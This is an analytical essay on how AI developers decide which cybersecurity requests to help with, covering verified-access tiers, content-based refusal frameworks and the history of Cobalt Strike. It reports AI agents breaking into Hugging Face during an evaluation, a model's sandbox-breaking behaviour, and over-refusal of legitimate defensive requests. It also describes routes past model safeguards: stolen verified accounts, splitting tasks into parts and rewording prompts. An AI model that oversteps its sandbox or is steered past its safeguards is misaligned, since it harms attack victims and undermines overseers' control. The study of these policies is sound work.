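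The benchmark has practical limits. The researchers ran each model once, reported no error bars, and could check results automatically for only 401 of the 1,290 phases. They also scored the task rather than the model's answer, and an answer may give more or less than a minimal proof of concept.

Two limitations matter more for choosing between a line at the exploit and a line at tradecraft. CyberDualEval has no phase for defence evasion, persistence, C2 or self-propagation, so it cannot show how models handle tradecraft or how much such help would add. It also counts refusal of an exploit as correct in every case, because Saebo and colleagues think any safety-aligned model should refuse one. A model that helped an authorised tester with an exploit would lose points, so the scores show how well models follow a rule against exploits but cannot be used to judge whether the rule is right.

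### What defenders lose

The main objection to the rule is that defenders also need PoCs to confirm reported flaws and test patches. Astra's public version will write patches but not the PoCs that could show a patch has failed.

Defenders also use PoCs to detect attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* describes a system that turns published PoCs into rules for finding traces of an attack in a computer's logs. Of the 45 vulnerabilities in its evaluation, 37 had a published detection rule. For 33 of those, a PoC was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days. Attackers could use the PoC in that time, but defenders could have used it to write the rule sooner. If models refuse to write PoCs for flaws that have none, defenders also lose this chance to write detection rules sooner.

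The loss can be serious in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Saebo and colleagues say that leading models refused to help with critical parts of Hugging Face's defence, and that the company switched to open-weight models it ran itself.

Supporters of drawing the line at the exploit can reply that verified users need not lose anything. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue, a level of access for approved defenders, raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for PoC exploits and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-teaming. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) already listed patch validation among Blue's uses.

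This is a good answer for a company with a security team, if the company gets approval before it needs the help. It is less useful to a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library and receives a vulnerability report without having applied. Even professionals had to wait at Astra's launch, because OpenAI first opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The completion rates come from OpenAI's own tests, and they measure what the model does for approved users, not how many defenders get approval.

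People without approval can turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did, and so can attackers. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested completed around 60% of the risky requests, so refusals by closed models do little to stop a determined attacker from getting exploits for known flaws. The case for stopping at the exploit is stronger for flaws that only the most capable models can find and exploit, because an attacker who is refused can't download an equivalent model.

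## The case for deciding by who is asking

A penetration tester and a thief can run the same code against the same server. The owner hired the tester, so only the thief is committing a crime. On this view, an AI developer should check who the user is instead of ranking techniques, so a verified red team would get help even with evasion and command and control (C2).

Deciding by who is asking is attractive because any fixed limit on techniques blocks some honest professionals, such as a red team that needs to evade detection or a defender who needs a proof-of-concept exploit. An AI developer that checks who its users are can serve both without giving everyone the same tools.

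Other industries already decide by who is asking. The seller of Cobalt Strike vets its buyers, and *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) compares AI verification to the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank confirms who a customer is before opening an account, learns what normal activity looks like for that customer, and watches riskier customers more closely. But a bank can see where the money goes, while an AI developer often can't see what happens to code after the user copies it.

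### The same request from two accounts

OpenAI published an example of this approach with its GPT-5.5 model. A user asks for an exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites run on. For an ordinary account, either the service flags the conversation and points the user to Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verified-access programme, or the model declines and offers a version scanner or detection rules instead. If the account is enrolled in the programme, the model builds a vulnerable server and exploit payloads to use against it.

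OpenAI now provides such access through Daybreak. The company's Cyber Abuse Policy applies the same principle. It lists exploitation, malware and evasion together and exempts authorised work, so permission matters rather than which of the three a user wants.

OpenAI does not decide by who is asking in every case. Its terms for government customers still bar "malware deployment or improvement", although government agencies are among the easiest customers to identify. The more likely reason for the ban is that an agency might use malware against people who never agreed to a test. If so, rules about who can get help with malware must be combined with rules about whom it can be used against.

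### How Anthropic's programme changed

Anthropic started with two schemes in April 2026. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The Cyber Verification Program, introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, was for security professionals whose work the safeguards were blocking.

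Approval under the second scheme had limits. In Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of 2 September that its recipient made public, the company lifted its default blocks on basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, in which researchers look for flaws in return for a reward. It kept the blocks on C2 infrastructure, mass data exfiltration and ransomware development for all users. The approval covered only one organisation's account and the uses the applicant had described. Until the autumn, a verified red team could therefore get help breaking into a machine, but not building the infrastructure to control it afterwards.

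Anthropic had been planning broader access since at least June, when it said it intended to give Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks. In August, it wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would first allow broader dual-use work on the Opus and Sonnet models, then provide Mythos-class access. On 6 October, it merged Glasswing into the verification programme and divided the combined programme into three tiers.

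| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, adversary emulation (imitating an attacker's behaviour), development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into "the highest-severity techniques" |
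| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None |

In every tier, Anthropic bars extortion, destructive attacks, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. These bans depend on what an attack does or what the user wants from it, but the September email ruled out C2 infrastructure whatever its purpose.

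It remains unclear whether red teams may now get help with C2 and evasion. Anthropic's description of Red Team Access does not list either as allowed or barred. "Offensive tool development" could include a C2 server, but Anthropic has not said so. The company also reserves research into the most severe techniques for Specialized Access without identifying them, so access still depends partly on technique, even for vetted professionals. According to Anthropic, organisations that joined before October keep their existing access to older models on the same terms.

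Anthropic's own test shows how much difference the tiers make. The company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. It made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

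That is a success rate of 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a rate of 67.6% for the model with no safeguards at all. On this benchmark, at least, an approved red team gets the model's full ability, and protection against misuse depends on having approved the right people. The test does not settle the question about C2, since a benchmark run without blocks is not a published permission. Help Net Security reports that, outside the benchmark, Anthropic still blocks red teams in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

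In November, Anthropic applied the same division to a new pair of models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Organisations can apply for Mythos through the verification programme.

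### Evidence and security controls

Anthropic asks for different evidence from different applicants to Red Team Access. A company's in-house red team has to prove that the company runs a security programme, for instance with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has operated for at least 12 months. The application has to give the team's name, leader and approximate size. The team also has to supply professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Government red teams have to meet similar conditions but do not have to prove that they have a security programme.

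An established testing firm needs to show only one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a catalogued vulnerability. A firm without one must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic also sets conditions for how a red team protects its access. The organisation must attest to background checks, devices under its own control, accounts on the company's domain and limits on outgoing network traffic. It needs phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which a fake login page cannot easily defeat. It must also replace its API keys, which let a program use the model without a person signing in, at least every seven days. On Anthropic's developer console, red teams must turn these keys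 off instead.

On the console, every administrator counts towards the 75-seat limit. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. An organisation can add only people from the team it named in its application.

Approval for a tier covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a testing firm needs a second approval before it can use its access for clients. The firm's own staff must then operate the model, and clients may receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed.

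### Stolen accounts and false statements

Anthropic verifies an organisation and its account, but it cannot be sure who is typing. An attacker who takes over a red team's account gets the team's access, which produced no blocks in 50 attempts, so such accounts are worth stealing. Strong sign-in and short-lived keys reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a thief can still use a seven-day key for up to a week. OpenAI offers optional protections against account takeover, which also cover Codex, its programming tool.

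Sharing is harder to prevent in the lowest tier. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to everyone in the organisation, including people who do no security work. Anthropic accepts this risk in a tier with far more blocks, though four attempts in its own test succeeded despite them.

False statements are a separate problem, because several conditions rest on the applicant's word. An organisation attests to its own background checks and network controls, and a reviewer may struggle to verify a redacted report. Anthropic tries to limit this by asking for links to sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and by warning that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

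Helton, a security practitioner, gives a discouraging account of the earliest version. He got approval in April 2026, within a few days of registering, and wrote that the verification "wasn't exactly robust". Anthropic told him by email that ransomware remained off limits, but he published a screenshot of Claude Code writing some. This is one user's experience, and it predates the evidence that Anthropic now requires from red teams. The control that failed to stop the ransomware was a block on a technique, so the episode is not clear evidence against identity checks.

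### Whether the target agreed

The argument depends on whether the requester is authorised, which even a perfect identity check would not establish, because authorisation applies to a particular job on particular systems. A certified tester with a spotless record has no more right than anyone else to break into a company that never hired them, and an internet address given to a model does not show whether the owner consented.

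Anthropic requires that someone approve each test in advance, but it relies on a promise that this will happen and doesn't see the permission for any given test. A developer could go further by asking for the owner's signed consent and limiting the model to the systems named in it, but this would be slow, and the consent could still be forged. The lack of proof matters less for work on an organisation's own source code, because someone who holds the full code of a private product probably has a right to it. It matters most for attacks on live systems, which red teams exist to carry out.

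Checking who the user is substitutes for checking that the target has consented. This is reasonable if verified professionals rarely attack without permission, which seems likely for firms whose income depends on their reputation. The substitute is weaker for customers who may have legal power to act against people who have not consented. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

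### Who is left out

An independent researcher who develops exploits can get Defense Access, which covers confirming that a vulnerability is real, but not the tier that covers exploit development. Anthropic does not admit individuals to that tier, however skilled or honest they are. A one-person consultancy can qualify if it is registered as a business and has a recent vulnerability credit or an accreditation in its own name. Without either, it usually won't qualify, because Anthropic then wants at least two certified testers.

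Other grounds for refusal have little to do with the applicant's conduct. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. An honest firm may be refused because of the country it works in.

Governments can also decide who gets access. Mediafax's *Modelul AI Mythos de la Anthropic a identificat vulnerabilități în sisteme clasificate* reports that in June 2026 the US authorities asked Anthropic to limit foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. More than 100 security experts and industry representatives signed a letter asking for a review. They argued that other models could also find vulnerabilities, and that limiting good defensive tools could put the United States at a disadvantage. Nationality is a poor guide to authorisation because it doesn't establish whether a tester has the system owner's consent.

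Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. AI developers help decide who gets that access, so a firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away may lose business to an approved competitor.

How much people without access lose depends on how good the restricted models are, and early users report large gains. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days, work that had previously taken a larger team months. Some of the Glasswing partners reported a total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic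 expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. All of these numbers come from Anthropic or its partners. They measure success at finding flaws, so they are stronger evidence for giving defenders a strong model than for giving verified users tradecraft.

Anthropic's Enterprise customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs, according to Help Net Security. This works for code review but doesn't help a tester who needs an exploit.

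Some organisations that could apply for an exemption do not. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi was baffled by Hugging Face's response to its July break-in. As he understood the reports, the company had tried to use the ordinary commercial version of Claude when it could have applied for an exemption. His criticism is partly fair, but a company that has never been attacked may not know that it will need one.

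Attackers do not have to apply for access. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, argued that attackers would not work within limits at Fable 5's interface and would go "straight after the capability itself". Open-weight models already give them a way to do so.

### Logs and revocation

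Supporters of verified access can answer many of these objections by pointing to the monitoring that follows approval. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse and bad actors. It also requires human review of automated safety flags, and it restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support such review. A reviewer who can see weeks of work may notice something that no single request would reveal, such as that a firm claiming to test its own systems keeps attacking other people's.

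Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion. This is a serious threat to an established firm, which has given its legal name and may depend on the model for its work, whereas an anonymous user who loses an account can open another. But a mistaken decision could also take the tool away from an honest firm in the middle of a job. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and block some legitimate work by approved users, and it offered an appeal form for both.

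Revoking access does little to deter someone using a stolen account, because the penalty falls on the firm that owns it. Anthropic also cannot take back an exploit that a user has already copied. Monitoring is therefore most useful if it catches misuse within hours, before an attacker has finished.

An organisation with a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero data retention on every model it covers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, under a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until then, Anthropic has to catch misuse by exempt organisations as it happens, because it keeps no record to examine afterwards.

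## The case for weighing each request on its technical content

A developer that offers verified access still needs a rule for users it has not verified. One possible rule is to weigh what the reply to each request would add to an attack against what it would add to a defence. Under this rule, it would help with some requests for exploit code or tradecraft and refuse others.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in detail in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute partly funded the research.

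### Problems with techniques and stated purposes

Requests that involve the same technique can differ a lot in potential harm. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for software that starts by itself, one for a Windows computer and one for a Cisco Meraki network device. ATT&CK puts both under the same technique, and a ban on persistence would block both. The experts who scored them rated the Windows request as low risk, partly because antivirus would probably notice a malicious program, and thought legitimate users would make it quite often. They rated the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices have weaker detection.

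The example is less clear-cut than it seems, because the experts also rated the defensive benefit of both requests as negligible. A developer that required some defensive benefit would refuse both, as would one that banned the technique.

Stated purpose is unreliable because attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two versions of a request to search cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy those files and delete the past day's activity logs. The versions differed only in their opening words, yet all three models refused one and complied with the other. Three leading models also refused a request to collect users' posts from websites that try to keep automated programs out, although this looks less serious than stealing passwords.

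Refusing an openly malicious version of a request was still reasonable. Few people gain by falsely claiming bad intent, so an admission of it is more believable than an assurance of good intent. Linder and colleagues told their experts to ignore stated intent, which guards against false assurances but also discards admissions. A developer could score a request's technical content and still refuse anyone who states a criminal purpose.

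Wording has also led models to refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,390 prompts from an American student competition in cyber defence, so all of the requests were legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove these statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

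Campbell and colleagues want models to get better at judging intent, for instance by taking longer conversations into account, while Linder and colleagues want developers to rely less on judging intent. The competition data show that wording is a poor guide, but not which remedy would work better, and current models may behave differently.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice between full compliance and refusal works poorly for cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. They therefore train models on the safety of the output.

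### The five parameters

For attack, Linder and colleagues consider the harm a single reply could do, because a small share of attacks causes much of the total harm. For defence, they consider the benefit across everyone who might make the request.

The offensive value of a reply depends on how much it raises an attacker's chance of completing a harmful action and how much harm that action would do. Its defensive value depends on how much it could improve security and how often legitimate users need it. Five parameters approximate these quantities.

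| Parameter | What it measures | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of the offensive process the model would handle if it complied fully | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm, assuming the user means to attack | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
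| Technical Complexity | The security expertise that the reply demonstrates | Non-expert; apprentice; practitioner; expert |
| Defensive Benefit | How far the reply could improve the defences of the user or their organisation | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often legitimate users would make this or a very similar request | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

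A model that checks a private program for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally to an attack. If it also writes an exploit for what it finds, it contributes meaningfully, and if it then looks for targets and attacks them, it has automated nearly all of the attack.

Offensive Risk can be high even when a request involves neither an exploit nor malware tradecraft. In one example, a user wants to change a hospital's backup power system so that it delays emergency power once the user's account is no longer active. Linder and colleagues rate the risk as very high because people could die. A developer that looked only for exploits and tradecraft might miss this risk.

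Technical Complexity affects both the risk and the benefit of helping. Expert-level help gives an attacker abilities they may lack, but it does the same for a small firm without a security specialist. Basic help adds little for either, because they could often find it with a web search.

The definition is deliberately based on human expertise rather than on what current models can do, so it stays stable as models improve. But it may overstate uplift, because an expert-level exploit adds little to an attacker's options if anyone can download a model that will write the same one.

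### From scores to decisions

A developer must choose thresholds before the scores can determine which requests to allow. Linder and colleagues offer three example policies and recommend none of them. The strictest allows only requests with low Offensive Risk and at least moderate Defensive Benefit. It would block a request to review a company's domain name settings and suggest security improvements, because the experts rated that request as medium risk. The other two policies use all five parameters and would allow it.

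The evidence for the framework is a set of worked examples. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests, scored them, and looked for pairs that had the same scores but seemed to deserve different treatment. They added parameters until they found no more obvious pairs. This is a reasonable way to find out what matters to experts, but it does not show that a model following the scores would stop more attacks or help more defenders than one following a list.

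Linder and colleagues also claim that their approach resolves inconsistencies in current models' behavior. The password requests do get identical scores, but only because the experts had to ignore the only difference between them.

### User history and the age of a flaw

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* proposed four criteria in 2024: harmfulness, technical complexity, user history and timing. Harmfulness here means how likely people are to misuse a given kind of request. For example, a request to encrypt large parts of a file system in a non-standard way suggests ransomware more than a concern for privacy.

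Irregular argued that techniques taught in an undergraduate degree carry little extra risk because they are easy to find elsewhere. Fewer people need expert techniques, and most of those people work for known organisations that could pass an identity check. The company therefore recommended some form of verification for requests above a certain level of complexity.

The 2026 framework has no separate parameter for history or timing. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation may deserve more caution than someone with a long record of defensive research. But judging users by their history puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, and a patient attacker can build up a harmless record.

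Irregular suggested that a developer might refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for flaws that most owners should have patched years ago. But defenders also benefit most from testing a patch when it is new, and exploits can stay dangerous well after a patch, as EternalBlue did. A waiting period would have to balance defenders' need for early testing against this lasting danger, and Irregular did not propose a length.

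The company also listed alternatives to simply allowing or refusing a request. A developer can allow it but monitor the user, allow it after verification, or refuse it and keep monitoring the user.

### Four requests compared

The scores below are illustrative, and no expert panel assigned them. They apply to a PoC that only confirms a flaw, a new exploit for widely used server software, a C2 server with no concealment, and a hiding tool that works with many payloads.

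| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Legitimate frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoC for a long-patched flaw | Minimal | Low | Practitioner | Moderate | Quite common |
| Exploit for a flaw patched yesterday | Meaningful | High | Expert | Moderate | Occasional |
| Basic C2 server for a teaching lab | Meaningful | Low | Apprentice | Moderate | Occasional |
| Tool that hides a payload from EDR | Meaningful | High | Expert | Moderate | Quite uncommon |

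The PoC and the new exploit score the same for benefit because each helps an owner deal with one vulnerability. The new exploit is far riskier, since many machines will still be unpatched. A red team can use the hiding tool to show a client a gap in its monitoring, but an attacker could reuse it across many intrusions.

The C2 server's design makes it low risk, because security software would probably detect it and anyone can already download a more capable one. The words "for a teaching lab" don't affect this assessment, because they only state a purpose.

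On these scores, the PoC is the easiest request to allow, followed by the C2 server. The new exploit and the hiding tool are much harder to allow. That order does not follow the boundary between exploits and tradecraft. A model that refused tradecraft but not exploits would write the new exploit and refuse the less dangerous C2 server. A model that refused both would turn down the new exploit, the C2 server and the hiding tool, and if it drew the line as broadly as the public version of GPT-6 Astra, it would refuse the PoC too. The strictest policy, as Linder and colleagues describe it, would allow the PoC and the C2 server and refuse the other two.

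A cautious scorer might rate the C2 server's risk as medium because a student could add concealment later, and the strictest policy would then allow only the PoC. The exploit's risk score will change as owners install the patch, but the framework does not set a date for rescoring it.

The scores also don't depend much on whose computers the code will reach, unless the request names them. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI agent inspect the target before deciding whether to attack it. The agent would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, and always agree to attack obvious practice targets. For everything else, it would weigh the context.

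This would help most when an agent runs the test itself, because a user who only wants code may not name a target. Most security work falls into the middle group, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, and an agent cannot reliably verify permission there. A blanket refusal would also leave a hospital's own testers without help.

### Splitting a harmful task

Someone who cannot get a tool from a model can ask for the tool's parts instead. Each part contributes little to an attack, so it gets a low score even if the finished tool would get a high one. Linder and colleagues partly allow for this by telling scorers to consider the most serious attack a request could reasonably support. But a scorer who applies that strictly to small parts will refuse ordinary programming, because a C2 server needs much the same networking code as many harmless programs.

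Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, which Anthropic described in 2025 as the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. They think it shows how requests that seem minor on their own can provide the decisive parts of an attack. They call their framework necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to add systems that look for patterns across requests.

Some evidence suggests that models can use context when they have it. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong et al., 2026) compared direct requests with conversations that approached the same task in stages, from an explanation to a limited proof of concept. Across 75 requests and eight models, full compliance fell from 74.2% for direct requests to 57.2% for staged conversations. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54.3% referred to earlier parts of the conversation, compared with 4.7% of those that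 remained compliant.

The test was easier than the real problem because the original request stayed visible in the conversations. An attacker could hide the goal or spread the parts over several accounts. Two of the eight models became more compliant. Full compliance with benign requests fell from 199 of 200 to 180, so honest users also lost some help.

Splitting a task across several requests is just as much a problem for a list of banned techniques, since a user can avoid asking for anything on the list by name. It is therefore a weak reason to prefer a list. It is a good reason to consider the user's history, as Irregular suggested in 2024.

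### Disagreement over scores

Even experts disagree about how to score requests. Saebo and colleagues had three experts rate PoC requests on a single scale and reported an agreement coefficient of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Linder and colleagues, who ask for five ratings, saw only minor disagreement about contribution but call estimates of legitimate frequency "highly subjective" because experts draw on their own careers. They recommend averaging several people's scores and using data on real requests to estimate frequency.

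Some of their own examples are hard to reconcile. They rate a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about traffic to certain addresses as a minimal contribution with medium risk. But they rate a request to set up a new intrusion detection system with a similar exception as almost no contribution, with low risk. The surrounding work is more useful in the second case, but the exception could hide an intruder equally well in both.

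The scales are not settled either. The paper defines four or five levels for each parameter, but Irregular's summary of the framework, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, describes three. Some of the paper's examples use labels missing from its definitions.

Fixed categories also depend on judgement, as Anthropic's placement of evasion and lateral movement shows. But Anthropic made those judgements once and published them, so outsiders can challenge them. Content-based scoring would require an automatic classifier to make five judgements about every request, and Linder and colleagues leave building that classifier to others.

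### Predictability

Anthropic discusses the trade-off between rules and judgement in its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave. Clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for users to manipulate, but they can work badly in unforeseen situations. Judgement adapts better to those situations but is less predictable and transparent.

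A red team needs to know whether a model will help before it accepts a job. Even the simplest of Linder and colleagues' policies is hard to predict. They describe it as allowing requests with low risk and moderate benefit, but a table in their appendix lists a request with exactly those scores as refused. The PoC and the C2 server in the four-request example have the same two scores, so it is unclear whether the policy would allow either.

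A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by scoring typical requests in advance and publishing the resulting rules. The rules might allow PoCs for flaws patched more than a set number of months ago, and basic C2 servers without concealment. Users would then know what to expect, and critics could challenge the scores behind each rule. The rules would still treat some different cases the same way, but this matters little where the potential harm is great and legitimate requests are rare, as with self-propagating code. Anthropic likewise prohibits some especially high-stakes behaviours absolutely but generally relies on judgement.

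## What Cobalt Strike and other red-team tools show about the line

Security companies had to decide who could have attack tools long before AI developers did. Some companies sell software that includes C2, persistence and ways to avoid detection, and some programmers give similar software away. Criminals use both the paid and the free tools. The history of these tools is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a supplier offers tradecraft to testers and tries to keep it from everyone else.

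Cobalt Strike, the best-documented case, is a commercial product that red teams use to imitate attackers. It dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Its central part is Beacon, a small program that testers place on a client's computer. Beacon contacts the testers' server, collects instructions and sends back results. The testers can then explore the network from that computer much as an intruder would.

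### Why red teams need tradecraft

In a penetration test, testers look for ways into the client's systems. It doesn't matter much if they are detected, and the client may even tell its security staff to ignore them. An exploit and a harmless payload are usually enough, as they are for checking a patch.

Adversary emulation tests detection and response. The red team imitates a particular kind of attacker, and the client finds out whether its staff notice, how long they take and what they do next. How the team gets in matters less, and some clients give it access to one computer to save time. Almost everything the team does after getting in is tradecraft. It needs C2 to control the computer, persistence because an exercise can last for weeks, and some defence evasion because a real attacker would use it.

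The need for evasion is the least obvious. If the client's antivirus blocks the red team's tool within seconds because it matches a signature, a pattern that identifies a known file, the client learns only that its antivirus detects that tool. The client still doesn't know whether its analysts would notice an intruder using a different one, or whether anybody reads the alerts at night.

Many organisations are slow to detect intruders. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response consultancy, investigated in 2025. Attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. In espionage cases, and in cases where North Koreans had got jobs as IT workers, the median was 122 days. The victims found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in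 the other 14%. Companies that call in Mandiant probably have worse intrusions than most, but a test that ends in the first minute can't show whether staff would detect an attacker over the following two weeks. Mandiant advises organisations to have red teams imitate current tactics and to time how quickly security staff detect and respond to them.

Some exercises don't need evasion. A client can set its antivirus to ignore the red team's tool and test only what the staff notice afterwards. Testers and defenders can also work together, running one technique at a time and checking whether it leaves a trace in the logs. The first method doesn't test the antivirus, which the client bought to stop intruders, and the second doesn't test whether staff notice an attack they aren't expecting. Red teams therefore need evasion for unannounced tests that include the antivirus, but not for all security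 work.

Red-team tools such as Cobalt Strike don't need to self-propagate. A red team has to stay on the systems that the client agreed to, so a person decides each move. The team also doesn't need ransomware that actually encrypts data, because it can show that it reached the backups without destroying them.

### How criminals got a product they could not buy

Propelex describes Fortra's vetting of Cobalt Strike customers as stringent. Sales restrictions also kept out some people with good reasons to buy it. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a complaint that the previous owner had limited cybersecurity vendors' ability to buy the tool, though they could have used a licensed copy to improve their detection of it.

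Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals have downloaded pirated and unlicensed versions of Cobalt Strike from illegal marketplaces and the dark web since the mid-2010s. It says the tool has turned up in malware and ransomware investigations, including those into Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti. The legal version comes with training guides and videos, so the agency says criminals who adopt the software need little skill or money.

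According to the National Crime Agency, an attack with a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike starts with an email. The victim opens an attachment or follows a link, which installs Beacon. The operator then examines the computer, steals data and downloads ransomware. This sequence does not include an exploit, so a model that refused to write exploits but helped with tradecraft would not have hindered the attack.

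According to Microsoft, a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike helped the people who attacked Ireland's national health service in 2021. By the time they demanded a ransom, they had taken over more than 80% of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. In about two years, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices. Microsoft also connects cracked copies with more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. That figure counts attacks by ransomware families that have some association with cracked copies, so Cobalt Strike may not have played a part in every one.

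State hackers have also used Cobalt Strike. Propelex, citing Microsoft, lists groups that work for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran. Such groups can presumably write their own tools, but a ready-made one saves effort. It may also make the intruder harder to identify, since so many others use it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that both criminals and state actors use cracked copies for command and control and to maintain access to victims' systems.

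Vetting controls who can buy Cobalt Strike, but it has no effect on copies that have already leaked. Fortra, Microsoft and the police all blame the tool's abuse on cracked or unlicensed copies, many of them old, rather than on customers who lied on an application. None of them has said how many approved buyers misused the product, so how well the vetting works is unknown.

Brute Ratel, a closed-source commercial competitor to Cobalt Strike, also leaked and circulated on criminal forums, according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

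### Court orders, takedowns and Fortra's 80%

On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about attacks, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Pallardy's *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* quotes Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, as saying that Microsoft could take over the domains and internet addresses these copies used for C2, freeing infected computers from the criminals' control. Pallardy expected the order to strain criminals' resources but not stop them.

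Microsoft had taken down malicious servers before, but only those that controlled a particular family of malware. This time it was removing illegal copies of a legitimate product, which its *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes as a larger and more complicated job. But an editor's note in SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) points out that attackers who share a platform to cut their costs also make it easier for the authorities to disrupt them.

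The police followed with Operation Morpheus. In the last week of June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation, the National Crime Agency and its partners acted against 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. They had taken 593 of them offline by the end of the week, or about 86%.

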